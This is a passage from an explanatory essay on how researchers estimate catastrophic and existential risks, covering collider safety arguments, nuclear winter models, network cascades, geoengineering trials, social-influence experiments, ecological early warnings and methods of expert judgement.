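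De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the number of people on Earth. The result, 120 deaths, is not a prediction, because the limit is only the highest risk that fits the astronomical evidence. Kent says this himself, and adds that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct. But he was asking whether the astronomical evidence was reassuring on its own, and for that question he was right to consider a risk at the limit. People who would refuse to run the experiment at that risk need another reason to think the true risk is lower before they run it.

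The group that had used the Moon accepted much of this. They had originally said that some of their limits left "a comfortable margin of error", but after Kent's criticism they removed such remarks and relied on their theoretical arguments. This made it more important to know how likely those arguments were to be wrong.

### Correcting for flawed arguments

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is only the probability of an event if the calculation is right. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Either the argument is sound or it is not, so the chance of catastrophe is the chance of X with A plus the chance of X without A. This gives:

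P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true, which is the figure a safety report provides. Suppose the reported risk is one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does, the second term of the formula equals one in a million. The first term adds about one in a billion, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

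With the same two assumptions about flaws, the correction makes very little difference to a large risk but completely dominates a tiny one.

| Risk in the report | Risk after the correction |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million |
| Zero | 1 in a million |

More precise calculation does not help in the last two rows. Refining the report's estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion would barely change the total, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility of a flaw.

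Nearly any doubt about the argument raises a reported risk of one in a billion, because a risk that small has almost no room to fall. If the reported risk were 50 per cent, the extra uncertainty could just as easily lower it.

### How often arguments fail

Nobody keeps a record of how often safety arguments turn out to be wrong, so Ord and colleagues look at errors in related work. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 articles. A statistical model gives an estimate of between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones. Since many serious mistakes never lead to a retraction, Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 or 2 per cent of the cases studied, even though a patient's life may depend on it.

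These figures raise the reference class problem again. Particle physicists reviewing the safety of a collider probably check their work more carefully than the average medical researcher, but they also study a less familiar subject. And an error matters here only if it affects the conclusion. A misprint in a table might need correcting without making a catastrophe more likely.

A few official risk figures can be compared with what happened afterwards. Price recalls that NASA managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure on each space shuttle launch, while the agency's engineers estimated about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The engineers' estimate was much closer, but it took many launches to show this, and a calculation about the end of the world cannot be checked against repeated outcomes in the same way.

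Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of failure separately for an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody knew then that radioactivity also heats the planet. In 1954, weapons designers at Los Alamos expected a test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT, and it released 15 million. They knew the basic physics, but their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium. A calculation error led to the loss of a spacecraft near Mars in 1999, because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

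The mistaken prediction for Castle Bravo raises some doubt about the calculation about the atmosphere, since it came from the same laboratory only eight years later. But the bomb's designers were trying to predict the size of an explosion accurately, while Konopinski and colleagues only had to show that one quantity was larger than another, and could overestimate the smaller one to be safe.

Longer arguments also have more steps that could be wrong. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument from exploding stars. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent, far larger than the risk the argument was meant to bound.

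They also think the Brookhaven reviews were flawed because the reviewers ignored the observation selection effect. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for it in 2005, five years after the collider started running, and still found a very low risk. If Thomas is right that survival records need no such correction, ignoring the effect was not a mistake. Experts may therefore disagree about which arguments have failed, which makes a failure rate harder to measure.

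### The risk that remains after a flaw

The chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is even harder to estimate. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, just as a bridge will usually stay up even if someone finds a mistake in the engineer's calculations. For a collider, that chance should be close to the risk that a well-informed person would assign without the failed argument. Someone who already thought strangelets extremely implausible might put it at one in a billion. With a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, the added risk would be one in a trillion instead of one in a million.

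Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the Large Hadron Collider, which CERN was about to switch on. They supposed that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths, and that the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overconfident to assume the chance was that low without further argument. Many physicists would probably have considered this view far too cautious, and the formula cannot be used to settle who is right. It is more useful for identifying the judgement missing from a safety report.

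Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but they say there is no plausible way it could, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. They also apply the correction to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, the overall risk in their example is about one in ten million, still a hundred times the reported figure.

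A second argument can reduce the risk if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. Critics of the Large Hadron Collider worried mostly about microscopic black holes, and in 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave several reasons why these would be harmless. They expected them to evaporate immediately. If that was wrong, the black holes would probably keep an electric charge, and those produced by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth has survived. If they were stable and had no charge, some of those produced by cosmic rays would have destroyed very dense stars that astronomers still observe.

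Like the checks on a false warning of nuclear attack, these arguments could still all fail together if they share a mistaken assumption. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend that different people repeat the calculations and a separate team try to show that the danger is real.

### From burning cities to famine

A nuclear war could set cities on fire and send soot into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. The soot might block sunlight for years and cause a nuclear winter. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than two billion people could die of hunger after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. Both estimates depend on a chain of calculations about fires, soot, climate, crops and trade.

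Congress asked for an independent review of the environmental effects of nuclear war, from small regional exchanges to a war between major powers (Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). The National Academies' report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), assessed existing research without new modelling and left out radioactive fallout. The committee found that some earlier studies had assumed far more warheads than countries now have, or that countries would use all of them. The committee proposed that future studies consider wars with 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, as well as a single explosion.

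The sharpest disagreement is about the fires. Xia and colleagues started with between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot already high in the atmosphere, rather than simulating the fires. In a 2018 study, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos had simulated the fires from 100 small weapons and found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove it within weeks. They concluded that such a war was very unlikely to cause major global cooling.

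Alan Robock and other researchers, some of whom also worked on the famine study, objected that Reisner's team at Los Alamos had modelled a sparsely built American suburb instead of a crowded South Asian city, and had stopped the simulation after 40 minutes. The team replied in 2019 that adding much more fuel did not change its conclusion. A group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that the effect on the climate depended heavily on how much fuel there was and how high the smoke rose.

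Past fires cannot settle how much soot burning cities would send into the stratosphere. Bombing caused firestorms in Hamburg and Hiroshima during the Second World War, but nobody measured how much of their soot rose that high. The National Academies committee also warns that old urban fires may be a poor guide to modern ones, because building materials, city layouts and fire safety have changed. It considers fires and their emissions one of the most uncertain parts of the chain of events.

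There is better evidence about what happens to smoke once it reaches the stratosphere. In 2017, wildfires in western Canada put roughly 300,000 tonnes of smoke there. Pengfei Yu and colleagues found that sunlight heated the soot, which lifted the smoke from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months, and that satellites could still detect it eight months after the fires. This supports the claim that soot can lift itself and stay aloft. But only about 2 per cent of the smoke, around 6,000 tonnes, was black carbon, the dark part of soot. The smallest case that Xia and colleagues considered involves about 800 times that amount. The smoke also disappeared faster than a standard model predicted, because chemical reactions destroyed some of it.

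The 1991 oil fires in Kuwait are evidence that large fires don't always have this effect. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells, and Carl Sagan, an astronomer who had helped develop the idea of nuclear winter, warned that the smoke might damage harvests in southern Asia. Most of the smoke stayed in the lower atmosphere and soon washed out. Neither case involved a burning city, so each tests only part of the calculation.

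Scientists can use volcanic eruptions to check the next step, from blocked sunlight to a colder climate. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, climate scientists predicted that the world would cool by about half a degree, and it did. However, volcanoes cool the planet mostly with droplets that reflect sunlight, while soot absorbs sunlight and heats the surrounding air. The cooling after a large nuclear war could also be many times greater than after Pinatubo. The committee considers the basic physics of sunlight and temperature fairly well understood, but notes that studies of the oceans' response rely on a single model.

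Crops are harder to predict. Xia and colleagues calculated that 5 million tonnes of soot would reduce the calories from the world's main crops by about 7 per cent over five years, while 150 million tonnes would reduce them by about 90 per cent within a few years. After Tambora erupted in Indonesia in 1815, Europe and North America had cold weather and failed harvests, so there is little doubt that sudden cooling would reduce crop yields. But researchers have mostly tested crop and ecosystem models under conditions close to today's. The committee points out that they cannot study sudden cooling just by reversing the results of studies of gradual warming.

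To estimate deaths from crop losses, Xia and colleagues assumed that international food trade would stop and each country would share its remaining food to keep as many people alive as possible. The first assumption overstates deaths if some trade would continue, and the second understates them if people would hoard food. The export bans of 2008 show that governments restrict trade when food is scarce, but not what they would do if most of the world's harvest failed. The committee considers human behaviour another of the largest uncertainties.

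Errors compound along such a chain. The amount of soot in the stratosphere equals the area burned, times the fuel per square kilometre, times the share of fuel that burns, times the soot per tonne of fuel burned, times the share of soot that reaches the stratosphere. If each of these five numbers might be twice or half the best estimate, the product could be up to 32 times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel, and the typical error will be closer to a factor of five. They will cancel less if a single mistake, such as modelling the wrong kind of city, affects several of the numbers.

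Correcting for flaws in these models could raise or lower the estimated death toll, unlike the correction for a tiny collider risk, which goes only one way. The committee recommends giving several models the same inputs and comparing their results, then passing a high and a low estimate on to the next stage. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee used the report's launch to urge researchers to pay more attention to the range of possible outcomes and less to the extremes. This seems sensible, provided that nobody drops the extremes just because they are hard to calculate. People dispute whether a war would put 150 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere, but few dispute that this much soot would cause a terrible famine.

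### Networks that depend on each other

In 2010, Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues modelled a simpler kind of cascade, in two networks that depend on each other. A power grid, for example, needs a communication network to control it, and the communication network needs electricity. Their motivating example was a 2003 blackout in Italy in which, by their account, the loss of power stations disabled communication equipment, which then shut down more power stations.

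In the model, each power station is paired with one communication centre, and neither can work without the other. To keep working, each must also belong to the largest connected group in its own network. The researchers remove some power stations at random, and the matching communication centres fail. This cuts other centres off from their main group, so they fail too, along with their power stations. The process continues until nothing else fails.

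If the links are random, a short equation gives *S*, the share of power stations still working at the end. Let *p* be the share that survive the initial failure and *k* the average number of links from each station or centre within its own network. The chance that a station or centre has at least one link to the working group is 1 − e^(−*kS*). In a single network, a station needs to survive the initial failure and have such a link, so *S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*)). With two networks, the station and its partner both need such a link, so *S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*))². The table gives the solutions for *k* = 4.

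| Removed at the start | Still working in a single network | Still working in two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | None |

The single network shrinks gradually and does not fall apart completely until 75 per cent of it has gone. The dependent pair still works in part after losing 38 per cent of its power stations, but collapses completely after losing 39 per cent. As in the Bronze Age network model, smaller failures would give little warning of the collapse. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a few highly connected hubs, which help a single network survive random failures, can make a dependent pair more fragile.

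The exact threshold depends on assumptions that no real system meets. A hospital or telephone exchange often has a backup generator, and a power station can usually run for a while without its normal communications. Later work by members of the same team found that if enough parts can manage without their partners, the sudden collapse becomes a gradual decline. The model also leaves out engineers, who can reduce the load or repair a line. It does not represent the physics of electricity either, so it could not have reproduced the rising voltage that blacked out Spain and Portugal.

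These omissions can reverse the conclusion. In 2017 Mertcan Korkali and colleagues compared this kind of model with more detailed simulations of power grids and their communications. In most of the detailed simulations, connecting the two systems more closely made blackouts less severe, because operators could use the communications to respond. In the most extreme case, where the loss of either system did great damage to the other, closer connection made them worse. The simple model is therefore good evidence that a sudden collapse is possible in principle, but very weak evidence about how close the world's networks are to one. Finding that out would require knowing which parts actually depend on each other and how long each could last alone.

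### Mirror bacteria

In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. They argued that such bacteria would probably escape both natural predators and the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and might spread widely and cause deadly infections.

Nobody has ever made or found a mirror bacterium, so there is no natural analogue like the cosmic rays in the collider case. The biologists had to reason from what they know about how living things recognise and attack ordinary microbes. As in the calculation about the atmosphere, they were predicting an unseen event from known processes, but they had no single comparison equivalent to the energy balance that could rule the danger out or confirm it. Biologists would normally settle such a question by growing the organism and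 testing it, but here that would mean creating the thing they were worried about.

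## What small trials can show

A trial avoids the problem with testing mirror bacteria if it is small enough to be harmless but large enough to be informative. Drug developers test first on cells and animals, then on a few volunteers, and finally on thousands of patients. In *Geoengineering Tensions*, Currie explains why this gradual approach is harder with a planet. An experimenter learns most by isolating one cause and varying it repeatedly, but that cause may act differently outside the experiment, where it interacts with other causes.

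The best-studied case is solar geoengineering, or cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight. In the most discussed version, aircraft would spray sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it would form tiny reflective droplets. Spraying a little sulphur would be easy, but producing a small yet measurable effect on the climate would be much harder.

### The case against small tests

In 2010 Alan Robock and three colleagues argued that nobody could test geoengineering with sulphur droplets without carrying it out at full scale. Their first reason was that a small trial could not show how large the droplets would grow. An aircraft can release sulphur into clean air and measure what forms in the first minutes or hours, but a real programme would keep adding sulphur to air already full of droplets. Theory suggests that the existing droplets would then grow, and larger droplets cool the Earth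 less effectively. Testing this would require a lasting cloud of droplets, which would spread widely. Even if researchers sprayed only over the Arctic, simulations suggest that the cooling would reach as far south as Cairo and weaken the summer rains of Africa and Asia.

The second reason was that a small effect would be impossible to detect. Researchers have to distinguish the change a trial causes from natural variability, the ups and downs of the climate that would have happened anyway. Robock and his colleagues estimated that 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year would cool the planet noticeably. It could also reduce the summer rains on which more than two billion people depend for food and water. With much less sulphur, any effect on the rains would be lost in natural variability, so researchers could measure the main danger only with a test large enough to cause it.

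### Size and duration

MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011) replied in *Can we test geoengineering?* that a weaker test could still be useful if it lasted long enough. They ran a climate model for 500 simulated years at a time, dimming and brightening the Sun in regular cycles of 2 to 64 years. Regular cycles help because researchers can look for changes in the climate that follow the same timing. A small, steady cooling would be much harder to separate from the gradual warming caused by greenhouse gases.

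The typical error in measuring the response, as a fraction of the response itself, is 1 / (*s* × *u* × √*N*). Here *s* measures how clearly a quantity's response stands out from its natural variability, *u* is the strength of the test in watts of sunlight per square metre, and *N* is its length in years. Because of the square root, a test at half the strength must last four times as long to be equally accurate.

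Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.7 watts per square metre, so a test with a strength of 1 watt per square metre would offset over a quarter of that. The table shows the formula's results for such a test, using the model's values of *s*.

| Quantity | *s* | Years to reach a 50% error | Years to reach a 25% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global temperature | 0.83 | 6 | 23 |
| Rainfall over all land | 0.66 | 9 | 37 |
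| Temperature in India | 0.33 | 37 | 147 |
| Rainfall in India | 0.27 | 55 | 219 |

A less accurate test could still rule out some extreme possibilities. MacMynowski and colleagues calculated that ten years of testing at a strength of 0.4 would let them be 90 per cent confident that, for a change as large as a doubling of carbon dioxide, the true response was no more than 1.5 °C above the measured one. That limit is loose, since the model's own response to a doubling was 2.2 °C, but policymakers worry most about the extremes.

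The reply holds only if the climate responds in proportion to the strength of the test. In the model, this was roughly true of global averages but much less true of local rainfall, where the weakest test gave a result within 25 per cent of the strongest over only about a third of the Earth's surface. If the real climate has a threshold that the model lacks, it could respond mildly to a weak test and severely to a strong one. MacMynowski and colleagues also dimmed the Sun in their model instead of simulating droplets, so they did not answer Robock's first argument, which they treat as a separate question.

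The two sides disagree less than they seem to. MacMynowski and colleagues accept that any test detectable across the globe would amount to "sub-scale deployment", and Robock's side would be unlikely to call twenty years of that a small trial. Robock and his colleagues seem to have overstated their case about global temperature, but they were close to right about local effects. In the model, detecting a temperature change in an area a few hundred kilometres across took more than 50 years at a strength of 1 in most places, and detecting a change in rainfall took longer. If a country's harvest failed during the trial, nobody could say with confidence whether the trial had caused it.

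### Mount Pinatubo

Volcanic eruptions can serve as experiments that nobody would be allowed to run. In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The half-degree cooling that followed faded over the next year or so as the resulting droplets fell out. The Asian monsoon was much weaker in the summer of 1992, and the ozone layer became measurably thinner. Two smaller eruptions, Kasatochi in 2008 and Sarychev in 2009, released about 1.5 and 2 million tonnes. Neither had a climate effect that scientists could distinguish from natural variability, which supports Robock's point about small doses.

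Robock, MacMartin and colleagues (2013), in *Studying geoengineering with natural and anthropogenic analogs*, also suggest learning from ship tracks, the bright streaks of cloud that form in ships' exhaust. They resemble the effect of deliberately brightening clouds over the sea.

An eruption is a single pulse, though, while a cooling programme would go on for decades. Land cools quickly when sunlight weakens, but the ocean takes far longer. Monsoon rain depends partly on the land being warmer than the sea, so a sudden dimming weakens the monsoon by cooling the land first. If the dimming continues, the sea gradually cools too and some of the temperature difference returns. In the model MacMynowski and colleagues used, Indian rainfall changed up to seven times as much per degree of global cooling when the dimming followed a two-year cycle as when it was slow and lasting.

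The weak monsoon of 1992, after Pinatubo erupted, therefore probably exaggerates how much rain India would lose for each degree of lasting cooling. The half-degree drop in temperature understates how much the same cloud would cool the planet if someone maintained it, because the droplets had gone before the ocean could adjust. The factor of seven comes from one model, but the difference between land and sea is well established. The eruption is more useful for checking climate models than for estimating the effects of lasting cooling directly. Neither an eruption nor a short trial can show effects that take longer to appear, such as changes in ocean currents.

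### The balloon that never flew

Trials of equipment can be far smaller. Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE), a British research project, planned to spray a little water from a one-kilometre hose held up by a tethered balloon. This would have tested whether the apparatus worked, but not any effect on the climate.

In September 2011 the project's public funder postponed the launch because the researchers had not discussed it enough with the public. More than 50 campaign groups signed a letter demanding that the project stop. The researchers cancelled the launch in May 2012 because there were too few rules for such work and because one of the investigators had applied for a patent on the technology.

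Hardly anyone thought the water was dangerous. Opponents feared that if cooling the planet came to look possible, governments and companies would have an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. This is a problem for the usual idea of a safe trial, because a balloon that had no effect on the atmosphere might still have affected emissions through people's reactions to it.

Currie takes this fear seriously but thinks that rules meant to make the research responsible may discourage the people who would do it well. Career pressures already make scientists wary of outdoor geoengineering trials, which are expensive, cross several disciplines and may well fail. Long public consultations delay the trials further, and a famous cancellation deters other researchers.

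Currie is also wary of scientists who give geoengineering a less alarming name, such as "climate intervention". That may be reasonable if the public exaggerates the risk, but if the public underestimates it, a milder name makes it easier for dangerous research to go ahead. Atmospheric scientists can judge what a spray will do to the air, but they have no special knowledge of whether it will weaken governments' efforts to cut emissions. Currie's argument seems right, although he does not measure how many researchers the SPICE affair discouraged. Harvard University abandoned a similar balloon project in 2024, after opposition had stopped even a test flight that would have released no particles.

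### Outdoor trials in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate. The money covered a few small outdoor experiments, such as thickening Arctic sea ice and exposing mineral samples to the stratosphere without releasing them. An American company, Make Sunsets, had already been releasing sulphur dioxide from balloons and selling credits for the supposed cooling. These releases are too small to affect the climate, and scientists learn almost nothing from them without instruments to track the resulting droplets.

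*A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) reports that research on stratospheric sulphur still consists of modelling, laboratory work, engineering and the study of existing observations. Gruener's organisation, Reflective, is a non-profit that promotes this research. Its plan borrows the phases of a drug trial.

| Phase | Main outdoor work |
|---|---|
| 0 (now) | None |
| 1 | Release about 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide to see how droplets form and grow |
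| 2 | Release more, over a longer period, to see how winds spread the droplets |
| 3 | Cool the planet slowly, with constant measurement and the option to stop |

Independent reviewers would decide whether the evidence justified moving to Phase 2, and later to Phase 3. Reflective estimates that reaching a well-informed decision about starting Phase 3 would take at least ten years and 370 million dollars.

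A release of ten tonnes could be informative even though it is only a two-millionth of what Pinatubo released. Model estimates of how much cooling each tonne of sulphur would produce differ by a factor of about two, and about 40 per cent of that difference comes from how droplets form and grow. Reflective expects Phase 1 to reduce the uncertainty about cooling by roughly a quarter, and the first two phases together to reduce it by about two thirds. These estimates come from a supporter of the experiments, none of which has been done. Ten tonnes also would not produce the lasting cloud that Robock had in mind, so studying how droplets behave in such a cloud would require a larger release.

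The comparison with medicine fails at Phase 3 because drug trials compare treated patients with untreated ones, and there is no second Earth to leave untreated. Phase 3 would also be the first phase in which researchers measured the climate's response, and it would itself be a form of deployment, much as Robock argued. The plan's earlier phases are still useful because they can show that the idea is bad before anyone reaches Phase 3.

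Governments and companies may not follow such a plan, because anyone who wants an advantage quickly has a reason to skip the slow trials. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 250 people in Reykjavik that October and a field still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) warns that states and private firms increasingly seem to want a strategic advantage from these technologies, while the rules lag behind.

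### Running the same market eight times

Social scientists also usually have only one history to study. In 1969 the sociologist Morris Zelditch asked whether anyone could study an army in a laboratory, and concluded that it was more realistic to study the small-scale processes inside one. But small-scale processes can give the wrong answer about the whole. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) gives the example of an auction. In real auctions, a low starting price can lead to a higher final price, even though a high asking price makes an individual value an object more highly.

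The internet made it possible to experiment on whole crowds. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to a group that saw only the names of the songs and bands. It divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All the worlds started with the same songs, no downloads and similar people, so any differences between them came from chance and from people influencing one another.

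Popular songs became more popular in the worlds where people could see the counts. The researchers measured inequality on a scale from 0, where every song has an equal share of downloads, to 1, where one song has nearly all of them. In the first of two experiments, where the songs appeared in random order, inequality was 0.24 among people choosing alone and between 0.28 and 0.42 in the eight worlds. In the second, visitors to the worlds saw the songs ranked by popularity. Inequality in the worlds rose to between 0.45 and 0.56, compared with 0.19 among people choosing alone.

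Different songs also became hits in different worlds. The best songs, as judged by the people who chose alone, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the others. Watts later gave the example of the song "Lockdown", which ranked 26th among people choosing alone, first in one world and 40th in another. Ranking the songs increased the differences between worlds by about 50 per cent, although a result like that had about a 6 per cent chance of arising by luck.

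The general pattern held in a third experiment, in which Salganik and Watts repeated the second with 2,930 people who were older and more international. However, the results of one experiment were nearly useless for predicting the other. Using a world from the third experiment to predict one from the second reduced the error by 2 per cent compared with guessing that every song would get an equal share. Predicting in the other direction increased the error by 3 per cent. The two groups had different tastes, which explains some of this failure, and Salganik and Watts call the comparison only suggestive.

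*Leading the Herd Astray* reports an experiment that showed some of its 12,207 participants a song popularity ranking in reverse order. Most songs then gained or lost popularity in line with the false ranking, although the very best songs eventually recovered.

Someone who had seen only one of the eight worlds would probably have thought its biggest hit was bound to succeed. Historians are in the same position when they explain why one bank or empire fell and another survived. The experiment gives them a reason to doubt neat explanations, provided that people's choices in the real case depended heavily on what they saw others doing.

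That condition holds in a bank run, where people have a much stronger reason to copy one another than when choosing a song, because the last to withdraw may lose their money. Salganik and colleagues also expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have advertisements and critics. But each visitor to the website made a few choices and left, and nobody could intervene as a central bank might. Copying also cannot change physical limits, such as how much grain is in store. The experiment therefore supports the idea that identical worlds could have different financial crises, but it gives no estimate of how different they would be and has little bearing on a failure that begins with a lost harvest.

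### Warning signs in a lake

Even if the outcome is hard to predict, it may be possible to tell that a system is close to a sudden change. In theory, a system near such a change recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Suppose each day a lake keeps a fraction *f* of the previous day's departure from normal and receives a new random push. If the pushes have a variance of 1, the variance of the lake's condition is 1 / (1 − *f*²). When *f* is 0.5, this is about 1.3. When *f* is 0.9, it is about 5.3, because most of yesterday's disturbance is still there when today's arrives. Slower recovery therefore makes the swings larger and each day more like the one before.

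*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) tested this on a whole lake. Small fish that eat tiny floating animals dominated the lake, which had only 39 adult largemouth bass to prey on them. The researchers added 12 more bass in July 2008 and 30 in the summer of 2009. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake had about 1,280 young bass. As these grew, they ate the small fish or drove them into the shallows. Larger water fleas then became more common, and the amount of algae they fed on swung up and down. By August 2010 the lake resembled a nearby one where bass had been dominant all along.

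The team tracked the algae with sensors in both lakes that measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in plants, every five minutes. During parts of 2009 and 2010, chlorophyll in the altered lake varied much more than in the other lake and recovered from disturbances very slowly, as the theory predicted. These signs appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

The warning signs did not necessarily appear before it was too late to stop the change. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that it was already under way and that they had not tried to reverse it. Members of the same team did try in an experiment published in 2017. They fertilised a lake until they saw similar signs that a large algal bloom was coming, then stopped, and the algae soon declined. Another lake, which they kept fertilising, had a large bloom. This is encouraging, but the researchers controlled the cause and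 could turn it off at once, which nobody can do with the carbon dioxide already in the air.

The warning signs do not depend on fish, so in principle they could appear in a climate, a fishery or a financial market. But Carpenter and colleagues deliberately created ideal conditions. They changed the lake slowly compared with how fast its algae responded, knew what to measure and measured it constantly. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* reports Carpenter's caution that such intense monitoring may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem. A system pushed quickly past its limit may also give no useful warning. The blackout in Spain and Portugal took seconds once generators began to disconnect, and harvests would not become more variable before an asteroid impact.

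The second lake is the hardest part of the experiment to reproduce for a worldwide system. A storm that stirred up the algae would have affected both lakes, so the researchers could rule out weather as the cause of the swings. When food prices become more volatile everywhere, there is no similar world to show whether the food system is losing its ability to recover or has just had a run of bad weather. Researchers can compare the present with earlier decades, but technology and trade were different then. People, unlike algae, also react to warnings. A credible warning that banks were becoming fragile might persuade regulators to strengthen them or depositors to take their money out.

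## What expert judgement and scenario-building can show

Researchers have no second world to compare with this one, so they often resort to asking people what they think. Many of the best-known estimates of the risk of human extinction are one person's opinion expressed as a percentage. Experts can draw on knowledge that no model contains, but there is usually no way to check their estimates.

### A review of 67 estimates

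In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) collected 67 published claims about the probability of extinction, collapse or a related disaster, covering 13 kinds of hazard. About 45 per cent of the sources, including every source on artificial intelligence, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument.

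Beard and colleagues identified ten methods and rated each on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the limited evidence. Handling of uncertainty includes whether people can state how unsure they are and correct for their own biases. Accessibility is how easily a small research group could use the method, and usefulness is whether the results help people choose and explain policies.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
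|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
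| Averaging a survey of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Giving some experts more weight | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured questioning and discussion | High to medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

A fault tree traces a failure back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Suppose a disaster requires two safeguards to fail, and each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. A Bayesian network can also represent dependence between them. If the second safeguard fails half the time when the first has failed, the chance rises to 1 in 200. Someone still has to choose the figure of one half, and when there is little evidence, the result depends heavily on that choice.

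Even researchers who use the same method can disagree widely. To estimate the risk that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic, two teams each combined the chance of a laboratory infection with the chance that it would escape and spread. Their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Beard and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every purpose, since each scored low on at least one criterion. They would like to see more structured discussion among experts, such as the Delphi technique, in which panel members answer a question separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The ratings in the table are informal judgements too. Without relying on them, Beard and colleagues also criticise people who study existential risk for often quoting poor estimates when better ones exist. They attribute this partly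 to reputation, since an expert who admits to being unsure may seem less credible, and one who sets out the reasoning clearly makes it easier to attack.

### Severity, cost and use

A nuclear war could happen without ending civilisation, so the probabilities of the two need separate estimates. Baum's *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, a reply to the review, gives the probability of an existential catastrophe from some event as *P*₁ × *P*₂, where *P*₁ is the probability of the event and *P*₂ is the probability that its harm would exceed a certain threshold. Baum follows the review in setting that threshold at the collapse of civilisation, which is lower than the usual one for an existential risk. Historians and political scientists may know something about *P*₁, but *P*₂ depends on how well the survivors would cope.

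Combining experts' answers to the two questions can produce a misleading figure, as an example with invented numbers shows.

| | Chance of war | Chance that a war causes collapse | Chance of collapse through war |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Second expert | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Third expert | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 9% |

Multiplying the median answers to the two questions gives 25 per cent, but the median of the experts' own conclusions is 9 per cent. Beard and colleagues warn about this problem in surveys on artificial intelligence, where researchers may ask separately about the chance that a very powerful system will be built and the chance that it would cause extinction.

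Baum also found that methods that are easier to use tend to give worse results, so a better estimate usually takes more work. He argues that the effort is worthwhile only if the estimate could affect a decision, and that many decisions do not need one. For example, a government choosing between two laboratory safety rules may only need to know which prevents more accidents.

Beard, Rowe and Fox's *Existential Risk Assessment* accepts that quality and ease of use often conflict, but argues that researchers could easily improve both. For instance, stating how confident they are would take almost no effort.

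### The 2022 forecasting tournament

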